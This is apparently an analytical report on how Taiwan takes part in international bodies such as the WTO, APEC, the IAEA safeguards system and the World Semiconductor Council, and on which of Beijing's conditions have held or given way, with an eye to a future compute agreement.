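Cameroon defended the "province" label, although the label might have first appeared by accident, since so much software copies the ISO list. According to Taiwan's foreign ministry, Cameroon called the label a reflection of its "foreign policy" and refused to change it, even after the United States and Japan supported Taiwan (Chao, 2026, *Taiwan withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over national designation*).

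Taiwan's WTO delegation objected that the label placed it under the sovereignty of another member, and that this was incompatible with full membership. It also argued that a host must give every member's representatives the visas and privileges they need to take part equally, regardless of the host's foreign policy. It warned that any member could face a host with a political grievance.

Taiwan had a good argument, because earlier hosts had found ways to admit its delegates and a WTO seat loses value if a host can attach new terms to it. But the WTO had no way to enforce that argument. Its staff could arrange a meeting and the Director-General could advise patience, but neither could issue a visa. A compute agreement that rotated its meetings among countries would give each host the same power over Taiwan's delegates. If the agreement also sent Taiwanese specialists to inspect data centres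 abroad, every country they visited would have that power.

Washington saw the episode as another attempt by Beijing to intimidate Taiwan, according to Table.Media's *WTO Ministerial Conference* (2026). None of these accounts traces the label to a request from Beijing, and a government that accepts the one-China principle may have used it without being asked.

Beijing approved of the result. On 24 March a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, called the one-China principle "the political premise" for Taiwan's participation in the WTO, according to Xinhua's *One-China principle is political premise for Taiwan's participation in WTO* (2026). Lin accused the DPP of "political manipulation" and promised that China would firmly support Cameroon in making the conference a success.

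Taiwan joined the WTO under a rule that requires only that a customs territory run its own external trade. Beijing can still cite the GATT chairman's statement, made during Taiwan's application in 1992, that everyone acknowledged there was only one China. Lin Jian's wording would turn that statement into a condition that Taiwan must keep meeting and that a sympathetic host could enforce at the border.

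### What the absence cost

Taiwan had not missed a WTO ministerial conference since it joined. Missing this one seems to have done little immediate damage, mainly because the conference settled little. Ministers ran out of time to extend a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, and sent this and other unfinished work back to Geneva. The WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026) describes how members resumed that work in May. Taiwan has a permanent mission in Geneva and could rejoin the talks there.

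Taiwan would have lost more by staying away if the conference had been more productive. Under WTO rules, a decision has consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so Taiwan's absence gave up its ability to block one. Taiwan also lost the chance to meet other trade ministers outside the formal sessions, which matters more to it than to most governments because it has few embassies.

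Ma Wen-chun, an opposition KMT legislator, worried that other hosts might try the same thing if they saw that a bad visa document was enough to keep Taiwan away. *台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議 林佳龍：未來要在「抗議中參與」* (周, 2026) reports Ma's questions to the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, in August. Lin said that only one delegate's details in the late document had been entirely correct. Ma asked why that delegate had not gone ahead while the others waited for corrections, since one person could at least have sat in Taiwan's chair and objected to a decision. Lin accepted that the handling deserved review and said that in future Taiwan should "participate while protesting".

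In June 2026 another host, Kenya, held the Our Ocean Conference, an international meeting on marine protection, in Mombasa. Kenyan immigration officers detained two members of Taiwan's delegation who had tried to attend a side event, and Taiwan withdrew, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan withdraws from ocean conference after Kenya detains delegates* (2026). Taipei said Kenya had also issued visas to Taiwanese scientists and then revoked them at the last minute, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya* (2026). Taipei blamed pressure from Beijing. The conference has no formal members, so Taiwan could not argue that Kenya had violated its rights as a member.

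### Seventeen rounds of talks for one APEC year

China, which claims Taiwan, hosted APEC in 2026, and the year ended with a leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

Taipei's bargaining position was probably strongest at the start, because APEC works by consensus. China volunteered to be a future host at APEC's 2024 meetings in Peru. A member of Taiwan's delegation told the broadcaster SETN that the talks with Beijing began with whether Taiwan would agree to China's hosting at all (三立新聞網, *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例*, 2026). Taipei wanted equal treatment as a full member and safety for its people in China. According to the Taipei Times, a Taiwanese official said Beijing gave written assurances in 2024 about the safety of all participants.

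A year later, with the hosting secured, Beijing's foreign ministry gave a different account, telling Reuters that the key to Taiwan's participation was compliance with the one-China principle and the APEC memorandum, "rather than any safety issues" (Free Malaysia Today, *China dismisses Taiwan safety concerns about hosting Apec next year*, 2025).

Beijing and Taipei held 17 rounds of talks between November 2024 and the end of the APEC summit, according to an unnamed Taiwanese official cited in webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). Beijing refuses to talk to President Lai Ching-te, whom it calls a separatist, and will not discuss UN bodies with a government that rejects the 1992 Consensus. It negotiated over APEC anyway, presumably because a host that excluded a full member would have had to justify that to the other nineteen members.

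Jonathan Sun, a Taiwanese diplomat, said the two sides had agreed in their talks on a model for the delegation's travel to China, Yeh reported for the Central News Agency. Sun refused to describe the model, citing confidentiality.

Most of the year's meetings went ahead without much trouble. By mid-May Taiwanese delegates had attended several rounds of meetings in China, and a foreign ministry official said they had not been treated in a way that downgraded Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported. Later that month a delegation took part in the trade ministers' meeting in Suzhou and offered to share Taiwan's experience with AI, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Over the year, more than 400 people from over 25 Taiwanese ministries and agencies travelled to China for APEC.

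Beijing could also slow down business unrelated to visas. Focus Taiwan's *China delayed Taiwan's 1st major APEC fund in 10 years* (2026) reports that Taiwan set up an APEC fund for health care in ageing societies in late May, after what its foreign ministry described as months of Chinese obstruction. Beijing could presumably have caused such a delay as an ordinary member in any year.

### Two ministers in September

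Ministers responsible for small businesses met in Guangzhou on 4 September (APEC 2026). Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, did not attend. The Taiwanese official who counted the rounds of talks said China had kept Kung out, citing political reasons.

Two weeks later the labour minister, Hung Sun-han, flew to Nanjing for a meeting on human resources. He was the first minister of Lai's government to visit China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026). On returning, he said China had given Taiwan the same rights and dignity as any other member. AsiaOne's *Taiwan minister says he was not 'belittled' on rare trip to China* (2026) reports that he had entered on the formal letter of invitation and had not applied for the "compatriot permit" that Beijing issues to Taiwanese travellers.

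The travel document mattered a good deal because a compatriot permit treats its holder as someone moving within China, while an APEC invitation treats the holder as the delegate of a member economy, regardless of Beijing's view of that economy's status. Beijing accepted an APEC invitation at its own border for a cabinet minister from a government it will not speak to in public. Six months earlier, Cameroon, which has no claim to Taiwan, had insisted on a harsher label.

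It is unclear why Beijing admitted one minister and refused the other. Hung is a former DPP legislator who had campaigned on human rights in Hong Kong and Tibet, so Beijing was not choosing the less objectionable politician. Both were full ministers, so rank does not seem to explain it either, even though Kung would have outranked the deputy minister Taiwan sent to the same meeting in South Korea the year before (Taiwan Today, *Deputy Economic Minister Ho attends APEC symposium*, 2025). The economics portfolio may have made the difference, because it covers Taiwan's chip industry and trade policy, but Beijing has not given that as a reason.

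Neither side described Hung's visit as a concession. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office repeated its May statement about the one-China principle and APEC's memorandums, and Taipei again rejected the statement, as Wu and Lu reported for the Central News Agency.

### An invitation by email

On 2 November, sixteen days before the summit, Lin Chia-lung confirmed that China had sent Taiwan's invitation by email instead of having an envoy deliver it. Lin protested an apparent attempt to belittle Taiwan but said that Taiwan would still attend and defend its rights, according to *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議* (謝, 2026).

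Taipei wanted Beijing to follow the arrangements of 2014, when China last hosted. Taiwan's experience that year was very different from its experience in 2001, when China also hosted.

| Summit | President in Taipei | Invitation | Taiwan's envoy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2001 | Chen Shui-bian (DPP) | Fax | Li Yuan-tsu, a former vice president | Beijing refused him and Taiwan stayed away |
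| Beijing, 2014 | Ma Ying-jeou (KMT) | Delivered by a deputy head of the Taiwan Affairs Office | Vincent Siew, a former vice president | Attended and met Xi Jinping |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Lai Ching-te (DPP) | Email | Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer | Attended |

*中國只發email邀請 卓榮泰：不輕言放棄出席APEC* (林, 2026) recounts that in 2001 Beijing insisted Taiwan could send only an official who dealt with the economy to APEC. In 2014, after the party in power in Taipei had changed, Beijing accepted a former vice president, though it had rejected one in 2001. In 2026, with the DPP in office again, it refused the minister responsible for the economy.

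Beijing consistently refused to let Taiwan's president attend the APEC summit. Ma Ying-jeou wanted to attend in 2014 and offered to meet Xi Jinping there, but Beijing declined, saying APEC was not a suitable place for the leaders of the two sides to meet. Cross-strait relations were then about as good as they have ever been, so Beijing would probably refuse a president from either party.

The personal delivery in 2014 was also something Taipei had bargained for. 魯 (2026), a policy researcher, explains in the opinion article *【觀點】一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函* that Taipei asked for a messenger of at least vice-ministerial rank and that Beijing agreed after talks. The delivery is therefore weak evidence of a custom that a later host had to follow.

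### Beijing's reading of the rules, and Taipei's

Asked about the email on 4 November, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesperson Zhu Fenglian said that Beijing had consistently followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice, and that Taiwan could attend as long as those were followed. Global Times reported the remarks in *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026).

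Beijing has a reasonable defence for sending the invitation by email. According to 魯, APEC's guidelines for hosts, revised in August 2023, treat the invitation to leaders as a formality and do not require an envoy to deliver it. The letter still used Taiwan's proper membership name, Chinese Taipei. 李 (2026) reports in *APEC邀請函涉矮化 洪申翰拿電郵：部長會議與領袖峰會性質不同* that Hung said hosts had always sent invitations to ministerial meetings by email, but that the procedure for leaders was different.

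The guidelines ask hosts to send formal invitations at least eight weeks ahead, which meant by 23 September for this summit. Lu (魯) suggested checking whether Beijing had met that date and whether it had also emailed the other members their invitations. If every member was invited by email, Taiwan had little to complain about. Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, weakened the protest when he told legislators that he did not know how the other members had received their invitations.

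Beijing's defence is weaker in Kung's case, because the 1991 entry terms barred only Taiwan's foreign minister and vice foreign minister from leading delegations. Beijing's claim about the one-China principle is no stronger, since Taipei's memorandum does not include that principle.

A week before the summit, Taipei named Shih as its envoy, as it had in 2007, and asked Beijing for a written guarantee of equal participation. China's foreign ministry replied that Taiwan's representatives could "attend meetings as normal" on the conditions Zhu had stated. The next day Lai said that all APEC members interact on an equal basis and that Taiwan was taking part on that principle. A spokesperson promised that Taiwan would ask for any unfair treatment to be corrected immediately. *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports these exchanges.

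Beijing was willing to guarantee safety in writing but answered the request about equality with a condition. The difference makes sense from Beijing's side, because it could promise safety to "all participants" without mentioning Taiwan. A written promise to meet Taipei as an equal would have read like an acknowledgement of Taiwan's sovereignty, which Beijing most wants to deny. Taipei might do better to ask for guarantees that a host owes to every participant.

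Shih flew to Shenzhen on 18 November, telling reporters that Taiwan would "go with a smile", according to Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). He completed the visit and returned the next day, without the kind of refusal that had kept Taiwan out in 2001. On 20 November, the delegation member who spoke to SETN called China's handling of the invitation a special case that set no precedent.

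Taipei had said the same about Cameroon. This is sensible because it denies future hosts an easy excuse, but it cannot settle the matter, because APEC has no tribunal to decide which practices count and members argue from what happened last time. Taipei itself cited 2014 when it asked for personal delivery. When China next hosts, it can cite 2026, and Taipei will have only its own protest to cite in response.

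### The Pacific Islands Forum

The Pacific Islands Forum, a regional body of 18 members including Australia and New Zealand, is a useful comparison because Taiwan is not a member. Under a 1992 decision by the Forum's leaders, Taiwan may hold its own meetings with the members that recognise it, around the time of the annual summit. The Marshall Islands, Palau and Tuvalu still recognise it.

Tonga, which recognises Beijing, hosted the summit in August 2024. The first published version of the leaders' communiqué reaffirmed the 1992 decision. China's special envoy to the region, Qian Bo, told reporters that this must be a mistake and should be corrected. The Forum then took the document down and republished it without the passage on Taiwan, though the 1992 decision remained in force.

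Solomon Islands, which had switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 2019, hosted the Forum in September 2025. Its government postponed the usual dialogue with outside partners, so the United States and China missed it along with Taiwan. The government said the Forum was still reviewing its rules for partners, but critics suspected that it wanted to exclude Taiwan without singling it out. Even so, the leaders left the 1992 arrangement in place. Palau, one of Taiwan's allies, was due to host in 2026.

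An unfriendly host could thus cancel a year's meetings but could not end Taiwan's place in the Forum on its own, because the Forum decides by consensus and that includes Taiwan's three allies. Consensus also limits a friendly host such as Palau, which can welcome Taiwanese officials to its territory but would need the agreement of governments that recognise Beijing to raise Taiwan's status in the Forum.

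### Attending or refusing

Taiwan refused to attend the meetings in Shanghai in 2001 and in Yaoundé, and withdrew from the one in Mombasa. It attended in Shenzhen under protest. By then, opinion in Taipei had moved toward attending. *洪浦釗觀點》中國APEC穿小鞋 台灣會員事實不變* (洪, 2026) argues that the 2001 absence did not stop Beijing's pressure and lost Taiwan the chance to speak. Cho said on 3 November that the government would not lightly give up its place. Lai Shyh-bao, a KMT legislator, wanted the government to explain what it would do if its protest failed, and warned it not to use the dispute as a campaign issue before that month's local elections.

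Accepting the visa papers would also have conceded more than accepting the email. A delegate who entered Cameroon as a national of "Taiwan, Province of China" would have used a document that assigned Taiwan to the PRC, and other governments could have cited it later. The email was discourteous at worst and did not change Taiwan's name or membership. Taipei tolerated the email, and even the exclusion of one minister, but did not accept a document that stated its status.

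The value of the meeting probably mattered too. The Shenzhen summit brought together leaders whom Taiwan's envoys can rarely approach, and the government had just spent months answering criticism over Yaoundé. Both explanations fit what happened in 2026, so the record doesn't show which matters more. That would become clear if a host offered Taiwan a valuable meeting on the terms in Cameroon's visa papers.

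## Which conditions have held and which have given way

Beijing does not always get what it asks for over Taiwan, so its demands alone do not show which ones it would abandon an agreement to defend. A condition is probably non-negotiable if Beijing has never accepted a regime without it, has accepted losses or risks to defend it, and has applied it to KMT and DPP governments alike. A condition is tradable if Beijing dropped it when it stood to lose more by insisting on it.

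Besides holding seats and receiving invitations, Taiwan follows the rules of several regimes it cannot join, and it has admitted international nuclear inspectors for more than fifty years. In a few other bodies, it has sat as the Republic of China because Beijing was absent.

### Nuclear inspections without membership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to make weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971, but IAEA inspectors visited Taiwan in October 1972 and have continued to do so since.

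The main legal basis for IAEA safeguards in Taiwan is an agreement that the agency, the ROC and the United States signed on 6 December 1971, six weeks after Resolution 2758. Washington had been supplying Taiwan's nuclear programme and had the right to inspect what it supplied. Under the new agreement, published in *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), Washington suspended that right for every item on a list the agency keeps, and agency inspectors took over. Taiwan promised not to put listed items to any military use and to report any new nuclear material they produced. If the agency could no longer do its job, the items would come off the list and the American right to inspect would revive. An older agreement, published in *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969), covered a research reactor Taiwan was buying from Canada.

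Later in December 1971, the agency's board accepted Romania's proposal to recognise Beijing as the representative of China. Declassified Romanian telegrams describe what followed. Romania opposed the inspections, so it had little reason to exaggerate how firmly the agency defended them.

The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported in March that the agency's lawyers considered the agreements with Taiwan valid unless the board decided otherwise. The embassy believed the agency had delayed publishing the new agreement until after a board meeting to avoid a debate. By April the agency was willing to inspect quietly while telling Beijing every detail, according to Aninoiu's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972). The United States, Canada and the agency's Japanese legal director insisted on going ahead, and the director said that dropping the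 inspection would endanger Japan.

The Romanian Embassy in Vienna reported in September that the agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, held that he had to inspect unless the members cancelled the agreements. They did not cancel them. According to the embassy, an American agency official was assigned to visit on 23 to 25 October, and Canada undertook to explain to Beijing that the inspections also served the PRC's security. The concern was that Taiwan would soon be able to produce plutonium with the Canadian reactor. Agency officials gave the Romanians an estimate of 10 to 15 kilograms a year, which is enough for at least one bomb.

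Beijing rejected Canada's argument and told the Canadians that it would accept no further contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections, according to Aninoiu's (1972) *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*. China's ambassador in Vienna had earlier said that Beijing would deal with the agency only if that contact ended. Yet Beijing had not asked Romania, a vice-president of the board, to force a decision, and the Romanian Embassy in Vienna advised against raising the matter there without being asked. Agency officials doubted that stopping the inspections would bring Beijing into the agency.

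Beijing joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and has held a seat on its board ever since, according to the agency's *Country Factsheets*. The CIA's *China*, a declassified intelligence assessment, says Beijing joined to limit criticism of its nuclear exports and improve its chances of getting American nuclear technology. The inspections in Taiwan continued. Beijing thus waived the condition it had set in 1972, at a time when it stood to gain from membership.

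Beijing did not soften its legal position. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, it called the ROC's 1970 ratification "illegal", according to papers the White House sent to Congress in 2014. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the accession to 1992. Taipei says it will keep to the treaty, and Washington regards Taipei as bound by it.

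The IAEA also changed its name for Taiwan. Its report for 1976 still used "China, Republic of", and the United Nations, when it circulated that report, drew attention to a note recalling Resolution 2758. The agency now writes "Taiwan, China". Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds in a footnote, "And Taiwan, China". A second footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory. The agency has long described its relations with Taiwan's authorities as non-governmental.

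Taipei has refused "Taiwan, China" as the name for a seat, but here it has no seat and little control over the label. Still, the footnote adds Taiwan to the total rather than to China's entry. The inspectors work in Taiwan under a different agreement from the one covering the PRC's civilian plants, and they deal with Taiwan's own regulator.

### How the inspections grew

The agency and Taiwan have widened the arrangement since Beijing became a member of the agency. In March 1998 a deputy director general wrote to the head of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council proposing the measures of the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors stronger powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. The council's head accepted by letter in June. Taiwan's was the first significant nuclear programme to accept the measures, according to the White House papers, and neither side had to sign a treaty. Beijing had been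 on the board for fourteen years by then, so reluctance to reopen an old agreement cannot fully explain its tolerance.

The 1971 agreement covered only items with some connection to American supplies. Taiwan closed that gap by agreeing to treat all nuclear material and equipment on the island as if it came from the United States. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have supplied Taiwan under the same arrangement, because they could not easily have made their own safeguards agreements with a government they did not recognise.

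Washington and Taipei made a new nuclear agreement in December 2013. Its parties are the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, the unofficial bodies that the two governments use in place of embassies. The operative text refers to "the authorities represented by" each office and so avoids naming a government. It requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan and forbids Taiwan to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. If the agency stopped inspecting for any reason, the two sides would have to arrange equivalent inspections at once, and the United States could review plant designs, demand records and send its own inspectors.

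That clause protects the system against Beijing, because a Chinese campaign to expel the agency from Taiwan would probably only replace international inspectors with American ones, which Beijing would like less.

IAEA inspections in Taiwan have continued under both parties and, unlike Taiwan's invitations to the World Health Assembly, did not end when the DPP took office in 2016. *IAEA* (2025), a web page of Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, describes both routine and unannounced inspections. According to the page, a Taiwanese nuclear expert has worked with the agency from Taipei's office in Austria since 1995.

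The arrangement is a limited precedent because it began before Beijing joined the agency, so Beijing never had to vote for it. It also depended on American reactors and fuel, which gave Washington a reason to be a party and a means of pressure. It did not always work, either. FDD (2021), from a Washington think tank, lists Taiwan with Iraq, North Korea and Libya among the places that covertly pursued nuclear weapons despite safeguards. Taiwan's unusual status was probably not the reason, since the other three belonged to the agency for all or most of that time. The White House papers describe the programme's recent record as "without blemish".

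This kind of participation also gives Taiwan no say in how the regime is run. Taiwan accepts the inspections, the reporting and the ban on enrichment, but unlike Beijing, it has no vote on the rules and no seat on the board that would judge a violation.

### Export-control lists that anyone can copy

The Wassenaar Arrangement requires less of its participants. Its roughly forty member governments agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including some chipmaking equipment. Each government then controls exports of the listed items under its own law, and the group sends no inspectors.

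According to the White House papers, Taiwan's political status keeps it out of Wassenaar and three similar groups, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods. Beijing belongs only to the nuclear group. Beijing's absence from the other three has not helped Taiwan join them, because their members are states and nearly all of them recognise Beijing.

Taiwan applies the lists anyway. Its list of "strategic high-tech commodities" follows the European Union's dual-use list, which incorporates the items that Wassenaar's members have agreed on. In a letter accompanying the 2013 nuclear agreement, Taipei's office in Washington said Taiwan intended to follow the nuclear group's guidelines when cooperating with third parties. American officials train Taiwan's customs and licensing staff in enforcement.

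Taiwan can write the regimes' control lists into its own law without Beijing's approval, because the lists are public. This method fails when a regime depends on members sharing secrets. Wassenaar governments tell one another about exports they have refused, so that a buyer turned down in one country cannot try the next, but Taiwan is not part of that exchange. It also has no say in which chip tools are listed, although its companies are among the largest buyers of those tools.

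### Central American seats under the ROC's own name

The Central American Parliament is a regional assembly that debates and recommends but cannot legislate. When it admitted Taiwan as an observer, all six countries that now send members to it recognised Taipei. All of them except Guatemala later switched recognition to Beijing: Panama in 2017, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador in 2018, Nicaragua in 2021 and Honduras in March 2023. These dates come from the Congressional Research Service and from Łuszczykiewicz-Mendis and Mendis (2025), in *Taiwan and International Organizations in US-China Competition*.

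In August 2023, at a session in Managua, Nicaraguan members of the Central American Parliament proposed removing Taiwan and giving its place to the PRC, and the majority agreed. The Asian Development Bank had kept Taiwan on under another name when Beijing joined, but the parliament did not. Taiwan had little to bargain with because it was an observer with no vote and no capital in the institution, and its only remaining diplomatic ally among the member states could not block a majority.

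The Central American Bank for Economic Integration has kept Taiwan as a full member. Łuszczykiewicz-Mendis and Mendis (late 2025) still list it among Taiwan's memberships, citing Taiwan's government. Most of the bank's founding countries now recognise Beijing, so recognition alone does not decide whether Taiwan can stay. Taiwan is the largest shareholder, and to expel it the bank would have to return its capital or find a replacement. Beijing has not joined, but if it applied, the Asian Development Bank's example suggests that the members would try to keep Taiwan's capital and change the name Taiwan uses there.

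Taiwan also remains an observer in the Central American Integration System, the wider organisation to which the parliament belongs. The organisation works by consensus, and two of its members, Guatemala and Belize, recognise Taipei. Taiwan had been able to use the ROC's name in the region because Beijing was absent, but after countries there switched recognition to Beijing, Taiwan kept its seats only where it had capital or where a friendly member could block its removal.

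### The record side by side

The table compares eleven bodies. "Approval" means the point at which Beijing's consent came into Taiwan's participation, if it came in at all.

| Body | Taiwan's name | Category | Order of entry | Approval | Taiwan's rights | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Assembly | Chinese Taipei | Observer | PRC already a member | Every session | Attends, no vote | No invitation since 2016 |
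| ICAO Assembly | Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration | Guest | PRC already a member | One session | Attends, no vote | No invitation since 2013 |
| Olympic movement | Chinese Taipei | National committee | PRC returned in 1979; Taiwan accepted terms in 1981 | In the terms of return | Same as other committees | Voters rejected a new name in 2018 |
| Asian Development Bank | Taipei,China | Ordinary member | Taiwan 1966, PRC 1986 | Name agreed with Beijing | Shares and votes | Taiwan ended its boycott in 1988 |
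| World Organisation for Animal Health | Chinese Taipei | Non-sovereign regional member | Taiwan 1954, PRC 2007 | Terms set when the PRC joined | Full seat | Lower status since 2007 |
| APEC | Chinese Taipei | Economy | Together, 1991 | Once, at entry | Full, but its president stays away | Envoy's rank varies |
| WTO | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | Customs territory | PRC first, by three weeks | Once, at entry | Full, including lawsuits | Dispute over its office's title; missed the 2026 conference |
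| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | Chinese Taipei | Fishing entity | Both in 2004 | Once, in the convention | Joins in decisions | Same name and category |
| IAEA safeguards | Taiwan, China | Outside, but inspected | Inspections 1972, PRC 1984 | Refused in 1972, not enforced since 1984 | None | Wider inspections since 1998 |
| Central American Parliament | Republic of China | Observer | Taiwan 1999, PRC invited 2023 | None | Attended, no vote | Expelled in 2023 |
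| Central American Bank for Economic Integration | Republic of China | Full member | PRC not a member | None | Shares and votes | Still listed in 2025 |

Beijing has been most consistent in refusing to belong to bodies that treat Taiwan as a second state. Beijing is a member of the first nine bodies in the table, and none of them lists Taiwan as "Republic of China" or plain "Taiwan". Taiwan joined the Asian Development Bank and the World Organisation for Animal Health before Beijing did, and both changed Taiwan's name when Beijing entered.

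Beijing has also given up participation to defend this condition, leaving the Olympic movement in 1958 over Taiwan's place there and staying out for 21 years. Its absence from the IAEA until 1984 is weaker evidence, because IAEA officials suspected that Taiwan was not the real obstacle. Even when cross-strait relations were at their best, KMT governments won no more from Beijing on statehood than DPP governments did.

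However, Beijing's condition is narrower than its rhetoric suggests. Beijing has not always required a special category of membership. In the Asian Development Bank and the Olympic movement, Taiwan remained an ordinary member and only its name changed. Beijing has not always required the word "China" or "Chinese" either. To protect its own entry to the WTO, it accepted a full name for Taiwan there that contained neither word. In both the WTO and APEC, it also settled for one-China language that Taipei did not have to sign.

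Beijing has insisted on its own approval in some bodies but not in others. Taiwan cannot attend the WHO and ICAO assemblies without that approval. Whether Beijing grants it has depended on which party governs in Taipei, and refusing has brought Beijing little beyond yearly criticism. But Beijing has never made its continuing approval a term of Taiwan's participation in the WTO or APEC, and it sits on the board of the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan, although Beijing once forbade contact between the two. Beijing seems to insist on approval when Taiwan needs a new decision from a secretariat that will not act against Beijing. It has settled for less when Taiwan already has written rights, or when another power would otherwise take over the work.

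Beijing has yielded most easily on the order of entry. It insisted on joining GATT before Taiwan, but it has not stayed out of any of the bodies in the table merely because Taiwan joined first.

The titles and rank that Beijing accepts for Taiwan's envoys have changed with politics in Taipei, as happened at APEC, but the labels that secretariats use for Taiwan have hardly changed. This suggests that Beijing treats rank as a reward it can grant and withdraw. It has less reason to bargain away a label in a UN table, which takes no effort to maintain and which many other organisations copy.

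### Whether the terms hardened after 2016

On one reading of this record, Beijing is pragmatic when it needs a regime to cover Taiwan. The Pacific tuna limits had to cover Taiwan's fleet to work, and a Taiwanese nuclear weapon would have threatened the PRC more than anyone. In both cases Beijing tolerated arrangements that put Taiwan under international rules, so long as they did not call it a state. The 2026 talks over APEC also support this reading.

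The opposing reading is that Beijing struck these bargains in a more flexible period. Beijing has since kept Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly and, by the Congressional Research Service's count, persuaded ten of Taiwan's diplomatic partners to switch recognition between December 2016 and January 2024. It has also targeted Taiwan's unofficial ties. Under Chinese pressure, South Africa ordered Taiwan in 2024 to move its office out of the capital, and the next year renamed Taiwan's offices there "Taipei Commercial Offices" without Taiwan's agreement.

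Börjesson and Chen say the PRC's position on Taiwan's participation is hardening, and cite the June 2024 legal guidelines against separatism. Chinese diplomats also now argue Beijing's case more aggressively. In *UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 Brooks No Distortion or Challenge*, Wang (2025), China's ambassador to Canada, accused "certain forces" of reviving doubts about Taiwan's status to help it seek more "diplomatic space".

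This evidence is strong on recognition and UN bodies, where Beijing had always claimed the most, but weaker on established memberships. Beijing has made Taiwan's membership in the WTO, APEC and the Asian Development Bank more difficult, but Taiwan still belongs to all three. Taiwan was expelled from the Central American Parliament after the balance of votes there changed, and it had held its place under a name Beijing never accepted.

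The date is also doubtful. The WHO issued its restrictive memorandum in 2005, and the animal health organisation labelled Taiwan "non-sovereign" in 2007, both while an earlier DPP president, Chen Shui-bian, was in office. But Taiwan also joined the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission under Chen, so a DPP government has not always prevented a bargain, although much of the negotiating over those two seats took place before he took office.

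The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is harder to reconcile with the view that the change came in 2016. Beijing led the bank's creation in 2015, so its rules show what Beijing prefers when it has the most influence over a new institution. Under the bank's founding articles, an applicant that is not sovereign can join only if the member responsible for its foreign relations presents the application or agrees to it. Taiwan had avoided that kind of sponsorship in the WTO. Ma's government had good relations with Beijing and wanted to join the bank, but it would not apply through China's finance ministry. It gave up in April 2016, a month before the DPP took office.

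Beijing's bargaining position has changed more than its principles. It made its concessions over the Olympics, the Asian Development Bank and the WTO when it was seeking entry and existing members could insist on a place for Taiwan. By 2015 it belonged to nearly every major institution and could found new ones, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The DPP has governed Taiwan continuously since 2016, so nobody can separate the effect of its rejection of the 1992 Consensus from the effect of China's greater power. A KMT victory would help show which matters more, because invitations to the World Health Assembly might resume while the AIIB's sponsorship rule stayed in place.

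Beijing has left most of the older bargains in place for decades, so they are a fair guide to the names and categories it can accept. They are less useful for predicting how readily it would agree to a new bargain, which would depend on whether it again wanted something it could not get without accepting Taiwan's participation.

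## Taiwan in semiconductor and AI bodies

Chinese and Taiwanese chipmakers already sit in the same international forum, and officials from both governments meet in an attached forum. Taiwan takes part in both as "Chinese Taipei". The newer AI groups offer Taiwan less. An American-led group lets it attend without signing, and the organisation that Beijing founded in Shanghai in July 2026 describes its members as countries.

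### The World Semiconductor Council

The World Semiconductor Council brings together the chip industry associations of China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The associations' leaders meet once a year and send joint recommendations to governments. In its June 2026 statement from Geneva, the council called its Taiwanese member the Semiconductor Industry Association "in Chinese Taipei" (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). Cliff Hou of TSMC led the Taiwanese delegation, and Li Wei of China Key System led the Chinese one.

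The statement names every member association in the same form, such as "SIA in China" and "SIA in the U.S.", so Taiwan's differs only in the place name. It refers to the laws of members' "countries or regions" and addresses its advice to "Governments/Authorities". It also reports chip sales in Taiwan separately from those in China, with 2025 growth of 22.7% in "Chinese Taipei" and 17.9% in China, and groups the island with South Korea in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region.

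Beijing let the Council meet on these terms in Qingdao in May 2025, with Nanxiang Chen of the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies as chair. The joint statement again used "Chinese Taipei" for the Taiwanese delegation, which was led by an executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC (World Semiconductor Council, 2025). Beijing allowed this while the DPP governed Taiwan, though it has always been most flexible about private bodies such as the Council.

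The associations also share data about their factories. In 2022 they set a voluntary 2030 goal for perfluorinated compounds, a family of potent greenhouse gases used in chipmaking. They measure emissions by a common method from the UN's climate science panel, and the published totals cover all six associations, including plants that their companies run in other regions. Chinese and Taiwanese plants thus already report to one body under the same rules. This is a very limited model for tracking AI chips, because the Council plans to publish only combined totals and its statement provides for no inspectors. Even on less sensitive subjects, only five of the six associations contribute workplace safety figures, and five take part in collecting water recycling figures.

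### How Taiwan's association lost its name

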